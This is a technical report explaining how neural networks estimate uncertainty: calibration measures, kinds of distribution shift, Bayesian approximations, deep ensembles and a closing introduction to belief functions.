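# Uncertainty estimates in deep learning: Bayesian and belief-function methods, and how they hold up under distribution shift

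## What a network's confidence means and how it is tested

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning studies how far to rely on each prediction of a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Engineers train the network by running examples with known answers through it and changing the weights until its outputs fit those answers. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kinds of animal in a set of photographs. Along with the predicted class, it returns its confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives to that class.

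People and other machines act on a network's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a hospital should pass a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network has low confidence. Both safeguards fail when the network is confident in a wrong prediction, which happens fairly often. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two test photographs that a well-known image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

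### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The scores can be any real numbers, so a further step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. For K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs gives a photograph a score of 2 for cat and −1 for dog. The softmax output is 0.95 for cat. Suppose another photograph scores −4 for cat and −7 for dog, a poor match for both. The output is still 0.95 for cat, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3 in both cases. The division therefore removes any information the low scores might have carried about an unusual input.

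In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) describe giving a picture of a bird to a network that classifies images as cat or dog. The bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so the network puts most of the probability on cat instead of the 50% cat and 50% dog one might hope for. A network can also become more confident as inputs become less like its training data. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, its scores grow in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the scores grow too, and softmax turns large gaps into near-certainty.

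### Two kinds of uncertainty

An output of 0.5 for each of two classes can have two causes. The photograph may not contain enough information to tell the classes apart, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or the network may have had too few examples to learn the difference, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains even if the true data-generating process is known. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely, as with the coin, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. The usual definition adds that more data removes epistemic uncertainty, but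 this claim is contested. Introductory surveys such as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aleatoric to Epistemic*, still present both definitions as settled, while Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention.

A single probability cannot distinguish randomness from lack of knowledge. If one coin is known to be fair and another could have any bias, with every value equally likely, the probability of heads is one half for both. The difference doesn't matter to someone who has to bet immediately. It matters when they can wait, ask an expert or collect more tosses, because these options can help them predict the unknown coin but not the fair one.

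### Calibration

Whatever its source, a stated probability can be compared with what happens. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p are right:

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of the two against each other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated classifier lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one figure. With n predictions in M bins,

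ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 800 are right, and 1,000 at confidence 0.6, of which 600 are right. The gap is 0.1 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known with this measure. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence in those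 classifications. In one of their runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. They did not claim to have proved the cause, and the finding describes the networks of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested newer model families. It measured each model both as trained and after a simple rescaling of its scores, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models.

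Calibration is measured on averages, which can hide errors in subgroups. If a network makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.9, and is right on all 500 from one hospital but only 400 of the 500 from another, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero, even though 0.9 is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. ECE also depends on the number of bins. And because it uses only the predicted class, it does not test the probabilities given to the other classes, which matter when the second most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one.

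### Scores that a useless forecast cannot win

A program can get a perfect ECE without looking at its input. If 70% of the photographs in a collection show cats and 30% show dogs, a program that outputs "cat, 0.7" every time is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its output doesn't help anyone tell which photographs show cats. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, gives this warning alongside its own ECE results.

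For this reason careful studies also report log loss (also called negative log-likelihood) and the Brier score. Both use the probabilities assigned to the classes and the class yᵢ that turned out to be true for input xᵢ:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (p(k | xᵢ) − tᵢₖ)²

Here tᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class of input i and 0 otherwise, and some authors also divide by the number of classes. Lower is better for both. The program that always outputs 70% cat has a log loss of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.42. A real classifier that gives its chosen class 0.95 every time and is right in 90% of cases is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.05, but its log loss is 0.35 and its Brier score is 0.185. The useless program is therefore better than the real classifier on ECE but worse on the other two measures.

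Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. To show this for the Brier score with two classes, suppose the true probability of the first class is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]. Its derivative with respect to q is 4(q − p), which is zero only when q = p, and any other q gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score.

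Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, derive such rules from decisions. Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of 10 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 1. If the forecast probability of illness is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 for treating and 2 for not treating, so the doctor treats. The forecast's score is the actual loss from that decision, once the patient's true condition is known. Any table of losses gives a proper scoring rule in this way. The common scores can be read as sums over a family of such tables, so a better score means better decisions across that family.

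The Brier score also splits into parts that show what ECE leaves out:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rates. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies for different forecasts are from the base rate, and reliability measures miscalibration. For the program that always outputs 70% cat, reliability and resolution are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, the figure above.

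Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a widely downloaded image classifier. They split the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection in 1,000 classes, into 10,000 for adjustment and 40,000 for testing. They first adjusted the network with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a single number chosen using the 10,000. Separately, they kept the network's predicted classes but replaced its confidence on every photograph with its average accuracy on the 10,000. Accuracy was 85.14% in both cases. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.094 to 0.026, while the constant confidence reduced it to 0.002, so the constant would look better in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. But its log loss was much worse, at 1.45 compared with 0.57 for temperature scaling.

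Part of that jump arises because Chidambaram and Ge spread the leftover probability evenly over the 999 other classes, so whenever the network was wrong, the true class had received a probability of about 0.00015. By the formula above, those cases account for about 1.31 of the 1.45. The Brier score, which penalizes tiny probabilities less, rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Both measures detected the trick, but log loss can depend heavily on a few cases where the true class's probability is near zero. It becomes infinite when that probability is exactly zero, as happened with two other recalibration methods in the same experiment. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, in that errors on rare classes barely change it.

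Researchers disagree about whether calibration error should be used in evaluation. Ferrer and Ramos would exclude it. If one system has the lower calibration error and another the lower error rate, a user cannot tell from those two numbers which to choose, but can from a proper score. They think miscalibration should be found and repaired during development, with a correction step fitted on held-out data. Chidambaram and Ge would keep calibration error but require a proper score to be reported with it. Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger argument on data like the training data, because the repair is easy there. But the repair needs labelled examples from the conditions of use, and after a shift nobody may have them yet. It is then useful to know how large the miscalibration is, because the user cannot correct it.

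### Four ways for the data to change

The usual guarantees of machine learning assume that the inputs x and labels y in deployment come from the same joint distribution as the training data. Distribution shift is any departure from this assumption, and different kinds of shift affect a network's confidence in different ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs; the right answer for a given input stays the same | Photographs become blurred or dark |
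| Label shift | How common each class is; the look of each class stays the same | A disease is rarer in the new clinic |
| Changed input-label relation | The right answer for the same input | A bank redefines which transactions count as fraud |
| New classes | The list of possible answers | A bird reaches a cat-and-dog classifier |

Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to underestimate, because each input looks familiar. Suppose a network trained on scans of which half show a disease gives one scan a 0.9 probability of disease, which is correct for that mix. The odds are 9 to 1, and since they started even, the scan multiplied them by nine. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same scan brings them to even, and the correct probability is 0.5. Without correction the network will look overconfident there, but someone who knows the new base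 rate can correct its probabilities with this arithmetic.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to detect, because the inputs may look the same as before, and a method that examines only inputs will then miss it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman return to the example of a coin, whose unknown bias can be estimated from repeated tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses or if a new rule adds a third outcome, "invalid". They argue that if such changes are possible at any moment, even assessing uncertainty becomes difficult or impossible.

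Researchers who work on neural networks mostly study covariate shift and new classes, but they don't all use the same terms. Gawlikowski and colleagues call the uncertainty domain-shift uncertainty for a blurred dog and out-of-domain uncertainty for the bird. Others use "out-of-distribution", or OOD, for both. This report uses OOD more narrowly, for inputs that come from a different source than the training data, often from a class missing from that data.

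### Three tests that papers often run together

Claims that a method "knows what it does not know" rest on one of three kinds of experiment, and a method that succeeds in one may fail in the others.

Tests of calibration under shift use altered inputs whose true class is still one the network can predict. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard version in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. A blurred image of a dog keeps its correct label, so accuracy, ECE and proper scores can still be computed. Ideally, as the distortion gets stronger, confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

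Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses inputs that belong to none of the classes the network can choose from, so its confidence can't be compared with its accuracy. The experimenter mixes these inputs with ordinary test inputs and measures how well an uncertainty score separates the two groups. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one. If two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3 and three ordinary ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. The result depends on the choice of OOD data. If the ordinary inputs are photographs of animals and vehicles, for example, images of house numbers are easier to separate from them than other photographs are.

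In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains or defers to a person. Researchers test this by measuring how the error rate among the answered cases falls as the threshold is lowered. The classifier should abstain on inputs it would get wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. For example, it should abstain on a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though this is an ordinary input, while it may still correctly label a snow-covered road sign that is far from the training data.

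Two artificial cases show that a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Squaring every confidence of a perfectly calibrated classifier, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, ruins its calibration. Detection and selective prediction still work exactly as before, because the order of the cases has not changed. The program that always outputs the base rates has an ECE of zero, but its scores are all equal, so they cannot be used to detect OOD inputs or to select which cases to pass on.

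Real methods can also do well on one test and poorly on another. In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling was well calibrated on undistorted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but its ECE rose steeply under strong distortion, and methods that average several predictions did better. Yet on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the temperature-scaled network had the highest entropy of all the methods. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, is large when the probability is spread over many classes, as it should be on such inputs. This is weaker evidence than an AUROC would be, because dividing the scores by a number above one flattens the probabilities on every input, including familiar ones, and high entropy on the house numbers helps only if it exceeds the entropy on the CIFAR-10 images.

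In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg therefore grade methods separately for detection and calibration. An approximate Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone gets a low grade for detection and a middling one for calibration, while some single-network methods that measure how close an input lies to the training data get the top grade for detection and a slightly lower one for calibration. The grades are judgements drawn from studies with different networks and data sets, and some are inferred from how a method works, so they support only rough comparisons. On testing, Gillis and Trappenberg state more firmly that good calibration on ordinary data is a poor predictor of behaviour under shift.

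### How the surveys divide the field

Hüllermeier and Waegeman sort methods by how they represent ignorance. Some methods keep a set of candidate answers or models and shrink it as data arrive, while others spread a probability distribution over the candidates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman find sets better suited to representing lack of knowledge, because a larger set means less knowledge, whereas a uniform distribution can mean either that the outcomes are known to be equally likely, as with a fair die, or that nothing is known about them.

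Gawlikowski and colleagues instead classify methods by the number of networks and whether two runs on the same input give the same output. This gives four types: single deterministic networks, Bayesian networks with random weights, ensembles of several networks, and test-time augmentation, in which one network sees several altered copies of the input. Gillis and Trappenberg focus more on Bayesian and ensemble methods, which they split into five families. They also separate the method that produces a collection of predictions from the formula that turns the collection into an uncertainty score. Without this distinction, a difference between two formulas can be mistaken for a difference between two methods.

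Belief theory lets a reasoner assign weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) covers eight belief models, including Bayesian inference, and three kinds of neural network built on such ideas. It classifies uncertainty by its cause, using "vacuity" for a lack of evidence and "discord" for conflict within the evidence. It also draws the older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently from Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Its example of aleatoric uncertainty is not knowing whether a die is loaded, while they count the unknown bias of a coin as epistemic.

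These classifications can place the same technique in different categories. Gawlikowski and colleagues classify a network that outputs a whole distribution over class probabilities in one pass as a single deterministic network. The 2022 survey lists it as an application of belief theory, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as related to, but separate from, the families they mainly cover.

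## Bayesian averaging over many networks

Training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Two runs that start from different random weights usually produce different networks of similar accuracy, which agree on the training photographs but may disagree on a new one. On the Bayesian view, a prediction should average over all these settings, weighted by their probability given the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that networks are overconfident mainly because standard training omits this averaging. An engineer who keeps only one network can't see where the networks disagree, and so can't use that disagreement to find inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer.

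### The posterior predictive distribution

Let w be the complete list of weights and D the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each setting:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D).

The prior p(w) is the probability of a setting before any data. Most researchers use a separate bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. The denominator p(D) is the average likelihood over all settings under the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. The prediction for a new input x is then

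p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Here p(y | x, w) is the softmax output of the network with weights w, p(w | D) is that network's share in the average, and the integral runs over every possible setting of the weights. The left-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, while the most probable network alone would give 0.9.

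The equation is uncontroversial because it follows from the basic rules of probability. Wilson and Izmailov describe ordinary training as a crude version of it that puts all the probability on the single best setting of the weights. That would be good enough if the data ruled out every setting that predicts differently. For neural networks, the data usually leave many such settings possible, so averaging should make a large difference.

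The first difficulty is choosing a prior, because a single weight in a large network has no meaning that an expert could hold beliefs about. The prior matters through the functions it favours. Wilson and Izmailov drew untrained networks from a Gaussian prior and found that images of the same handwritten digit got more strongly correlated scores than images of different digits, so the network's design already builds in some sensible expectations. *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024) still lists the choice of prior among the field's main challenges. The second difficulty is computational, because nobody can evaluate an integral over millions of weights exactly. Every practical method approximates it, most often by averaging the predictions of a limited number of networks.

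### Splitting the entropy

The spread of predictions among the networks gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Write p̄ for the averaged prediction, H for entropy and E for an average over the posterior. Then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I(y; w).

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, E[H(p)], measures how uncertain the individual networks' predictions are on average. The mutual information, I(y; w), measures how much learning the right weights would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the label. Researchers interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

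Two equally probable networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is 0.693 nats (using natural logarithms). Each network alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both networks instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the expected entropy is 0.693 and the mutual information is zero because the two predictions are identical. Researchers dispute whether expected entropy and mutual information separate noise from lack of knowledge.

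Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive how mutual information behaves with a large amount of training data, assuming that the model has the correct form. With two classes, it is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of one class. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so mutual information does too. The denominator makes the same spread count for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 nats at p = 0.5 but about 0.026 at p = 0.95.

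### Approximations around a single solution

The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, called modes. Each mode is a region of settings that fit the data well, and the settings between modes fit badly. Some modes are copies of each other, since swapping two units inside a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but others correspond to different functions. The approximations that need the least computation describe only one mode.

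Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each weight. Training adjusts these means and variances to maximize

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The first term is higher when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes moving q away from the prior. Maximizing the whole expression makes the divergence from q to the posterior as small as q's shape allows. This method has twice as many numbers to learn as ordinary training, and each prediction requires several draws from q. The usual form treats the weights as independent, although they are not. The divergence from q to the posterior is also very large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so q tends to settle inside one mode instead of spreading across several.

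Monte Carlo dropout needs less work. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which prevents them from relying too much on each other. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. This is a form of variational inference in which sampling from q sets random groups of the learned weights to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that its weakness is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularizes training and how large the uncertainty estimates are. The sampled networks are also highly correlated and stay near one solution, so the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

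The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and treats its weights as a peak of the posterior. Near that peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly quadratic, so the posterior is roughly Gaussian. The covariance of the Gaussian is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The variance is therefore small in directions where the loss curves sharply.

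For a network with 10 million weights, the Hessian has 100 trillion entries, so engineers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. A last layer that turns 512 features into 10 class scores has 5,130 weights, including one constant per class, and a Hessian of about 26 million entries. The method runs after training and takes about as long as a few more passes through the data.

Averaging over the last layer's weights alone reduces the overconfidence, described earlier, on inputs far from the training data. The scores still grow with distance, but their standard deviation grows too, so the gap between scores no longer leads to near-certainty. However, a last-layer method treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers give a bird the features of a cat, the last layer cannot detect the mistake.

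Papamarkou and colleagues add two criticisms of Gaussian approximations. A Gaussian can fit the posterior's peak badly, so that sampled networks perform poorly and their average is underconfident. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the peak reduces this problem. The approximate posterior also depends on how the network is parameterized, so two equivalent parameterizations can give different uncertainties. Papamarkou and colleagues consider this second flaw arguably the most fundamental.

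### Sampling from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves at random through the possible weight settings so that, in the long run, the time it spends in each region is proportional to that region's posterior probability. The weights saved along the way serve as samples from the posterior. The method does not assume a particular shape for the posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In its standard form, every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers mostly use it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

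Stochastic-gradient methods use small random batches of data, as ordinary training does. The simplest, Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

w ← w + (ε/2) · g + noise of variance ε,

where ε is the step size and g is the batch estimate of the gradient of log p(w | D). Without the noise this would be ordinary gradient training. The noise keeps the weights moving around the peak instead of settling on it. Most versions omit the accept-or-reject rule, which introduces a small bias. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that a poor starting point and too few samples usually cause larger errors than this bias does. They also concede that the methods are very sensitive to step size, batch size and noise level, and that nobody can guarantee that a chain has covered the posterior of a large network.

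### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of M networks, each trained in the ordinary way on the same data but from a different random start. The method is not designed to describe the posterior. Five networks are common, and each additional network improves the predictions less. The networks usually end in different modes of the posterior, which is the standard explanation of why ensembles have outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in many benchmarks.

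Averaging also guarantees that, on any example, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the members. If two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on ensembles for predicting El Niño, calls this perhaps the most important property of ensembles. The best member can still do better than the ensemble on a given data set, although in practice the ensemble usually beats every member.

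Gillis and Trappenberg report that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. They also report that common measures on ordinary test data overstate this advantage unless researchers calibrate every method before comparing them.

Ensemble methods designed to use less computation or memory often lose the variety among members. Snapshot ensembles save several networks from one training run, and these tend to lie in the same mode. In BatchEnsemble, all members share the same weight matrices, which are multiplied by small adjustments specific to each member. Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that its members compute almost the same function, so it behaves more like a single network.

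### One network that measures distance

Another family of methods estimates uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data, using one pass through one network. The network's internal representation must roughly preserve distances between inputs, but ordinary training may give an unfamiliar input, such as a bird, nearly the same representation as the cats in the training data. Spectral normalization helps by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.

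SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows away from the training examples. DDU instead fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training data. It uses low density to indicate epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP close to deep ensembles, with little more computation than one network. But these methods do not represent disagreement between functions that fit the data, and their reliability varies with the architecture and training procedure.

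| Method | Extra training | Passes per prediction | Solutions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Twice the parameters | One per draw | One |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if dropout is already in use | One per draw | One |
| Last-layer Laplace | A short step afterwards | One | One |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | About one more run per chain, according to Sommer and Rügamer | One per saved sample | Usually one per chain |
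| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M | Up to M |
| SNGP, DDU | One modified run | About one | One |

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method. Wilson and Izmailov object that Bayesian inference aims to compute the posterior predictive distribution, and that this doesn't require approximating the whole posterior accurately. A second network from the same mode of the posterior often makes nearly the same predictions as the first and so adds little to the average, while a network from another mode can add a lot.

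In a test on a small regression problem, 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo closely approximated the true Bayesian average. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that result. Variational inference was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes, by contrast, that ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, because even an infinite one would not converge to the true posterior. Ensemble members sit at the posterior's peaks, so adding more of them never fills in the region around each peak, and every member counts equally however much posterior probability its peak holds. Sommer and Rügamer accept ensembles as valid approximations only in special cases. However, the El Niño paper also notes that ensemble methods with convergence guarantees have not beaten plain ensembles.

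Wilson and Izmailov's extension, MultiSWAG, covers some of the missing region. It fits a Gaussian to the weights each network passes through late in training, then draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. It takes no more training time than an ensemble, though prediction takes more computation, and its log loss was clearly lower on heavily blurred images.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) defends the Bayesian label differently, by showing that an ensemble computes an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data. This prior is strange because it gives zero probability to all but a few isolated weight settings, which nobody could have named before training. The result explains what an ensemble computes, but it does not make the spread among members a reasonable measure of what was unknown before training.

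The link to Bayesian inference is closer for infinitely wide networks, whose training is simple enough to analyse exactly. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies a method that trains one network to imitate a fixed random one and uses the first network's remaining error to indicate how unfamiliar an input is. In the infinite-width limit, a modified version of this error is a random draw from the exact Bayesian predictive distribution, shifted to mean zero. Real networks have finite width, so the equivalence is at best approximate for them.

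Jain and Bates start with how much a prediction would change if someone had collected a different training set, rather than with the posterior. The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by randomly reweighting the existing examples and retraining. Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information among the retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows, provided the model has the correct form and the data can identify its parameters.

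A retrained neural network differs from the original because of both the reweighted data and the new random start. The bootstrap estimate therefore splits into two parts:

I_bootstrap = I_resampling + I_seeds.

The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only random initialization and other randomness in training. To measure the effect of varying the data, Jain and Bates trained ensembles on reweighted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of 900 skin-lesion images and a set of 120,000 news articles. The part of the uncertainty due to resampling the data was on average between 0.21 and 0.55 times the part due to random seeds. An ordinary ensemble's estimate was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part and ranked the test cases in much the same order.

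Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty. But the same ratios imply that an ensemble captures only about 54% to 78% of the bootstrap total, and the share is lowest for the skin lesions, where data are scarcest and the estimate matters most. They also suggest that training more networks may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That advice is doubtful, because the networks can disagree only where the data don't settle the prediction, and new data could reduce that disagreement too.

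### Making Bayesian methods scale

Papamarkou and 24 co-authors, including Wilson and Rügamer, make the broadest recent case for Bayesian deep learning. They argue that, besides flagging uncertain predictions, it lets experts build existing knowledge into the prior, which helps when data are scarce. It also gives a natural rule for learning over time, since the posterior from the old data can serve as the prior for the new.

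In 2024, they considered it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method could beat deep ensembles. They also accepted that if uncertainty estimates take much more computing power than ordinary training, it may be wiser to use that power for a more accurate model.

Two newer variational methods are designed to reduce that computation. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn a distribution over the last layer during training and calculate the prediction with a formula, without sampling. IVON builds variational inference into the optimizer, the program that updates the weights during training, so that it also learns a variance for each weight.

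*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested IVON on networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. Within the range of conditions covered in pre-training, averaging over IVON's draws improved the log score by 0.2% to 2.5% compared with using only the mean weights. The gain was smaller for larger networks and levelled off at about eight draws. Deep ensembles improved on their average member by 1.7% to 3.1% in the same range, but the two sets of figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods directly. On tables with 1,000 rows, an ensemble did about as well as a single network of the next larger size, so using a larger network is an alternative to averaging.

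Sommer and Rügamer make a stronger claim, that sampling is now ready to replace these approximations. They say that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. Their preferred method starts a chain from each member of a deep ensemble. In a small regression task, 1,000 samples from one chain did as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train. They also collect results on larger networks, where lower log loss and higher AUROC are better:

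| Network | Measure | Compared with | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights | Log loss | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Log loss | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | Log loss | One network with weights averaged over training | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion weights sampled | AUROC for OOD detection | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.95 |

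Sommer led the work behind the first two results, the only ones with a deep ensemble as the baseline. Their accuracy equalled the ensemble's or exceeded it by one percentage point. In the Llama experiment, sampling improved out-of-distribution detection but raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. The evidence for networks with tens of millions of weights is promising but thin, and independent comparisons with well-tuned ensembles would strengthen it.

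Prediction still takes a lot of computation even if training does not. Each saved sample requires its own pass, so in the small regression task the chain needs 1,000 passes, compared with 35 for the ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation to run as a single network, and they call for methods that compress many samples into a few. For the largest models, they propose sampling only a small set of added weights and keeping the rest fixed. The uncertainty estimate then leaves out any uncertainty about the fixed weights, as it does in last-layer methods.

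## Belief functions in place of probabilities

Bayesian averaging still produces one probability per class, which cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from one that nobody has ever tossed. Supporters of belief functions want the output to show this difference. A belief function splits the weight equally between heads and tails for the fair coin, but gives all of it to the pair for the untossed coin, so the degrees of belief in heads and in tails are both zero.

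Spreading probability evenly also makes the answer depend on how someone lists the options. A person who knows nothing about an animal might list "cat" and "dog" and give dog a probability of 1/2. If the list is "cat", "poodle" and "other dog", the same method gives dog 2/3, although the person has learned nothing. A belief function puts all the weight on the whole list in both cases.

The mathematics comes from statistics, where Dempster (1967) showed that when each outcome of a random process is compatible with several answers to a question, every answer has a lower and an upper probability. Glenn Shafer turned this into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) and renamed the lower probabilities degrees of belief. Shafer recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016) that hardly anyone else took up the theory until 1981, when three papers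 at an artificial intelligence conference proposed it for reasoning under uncertainty.

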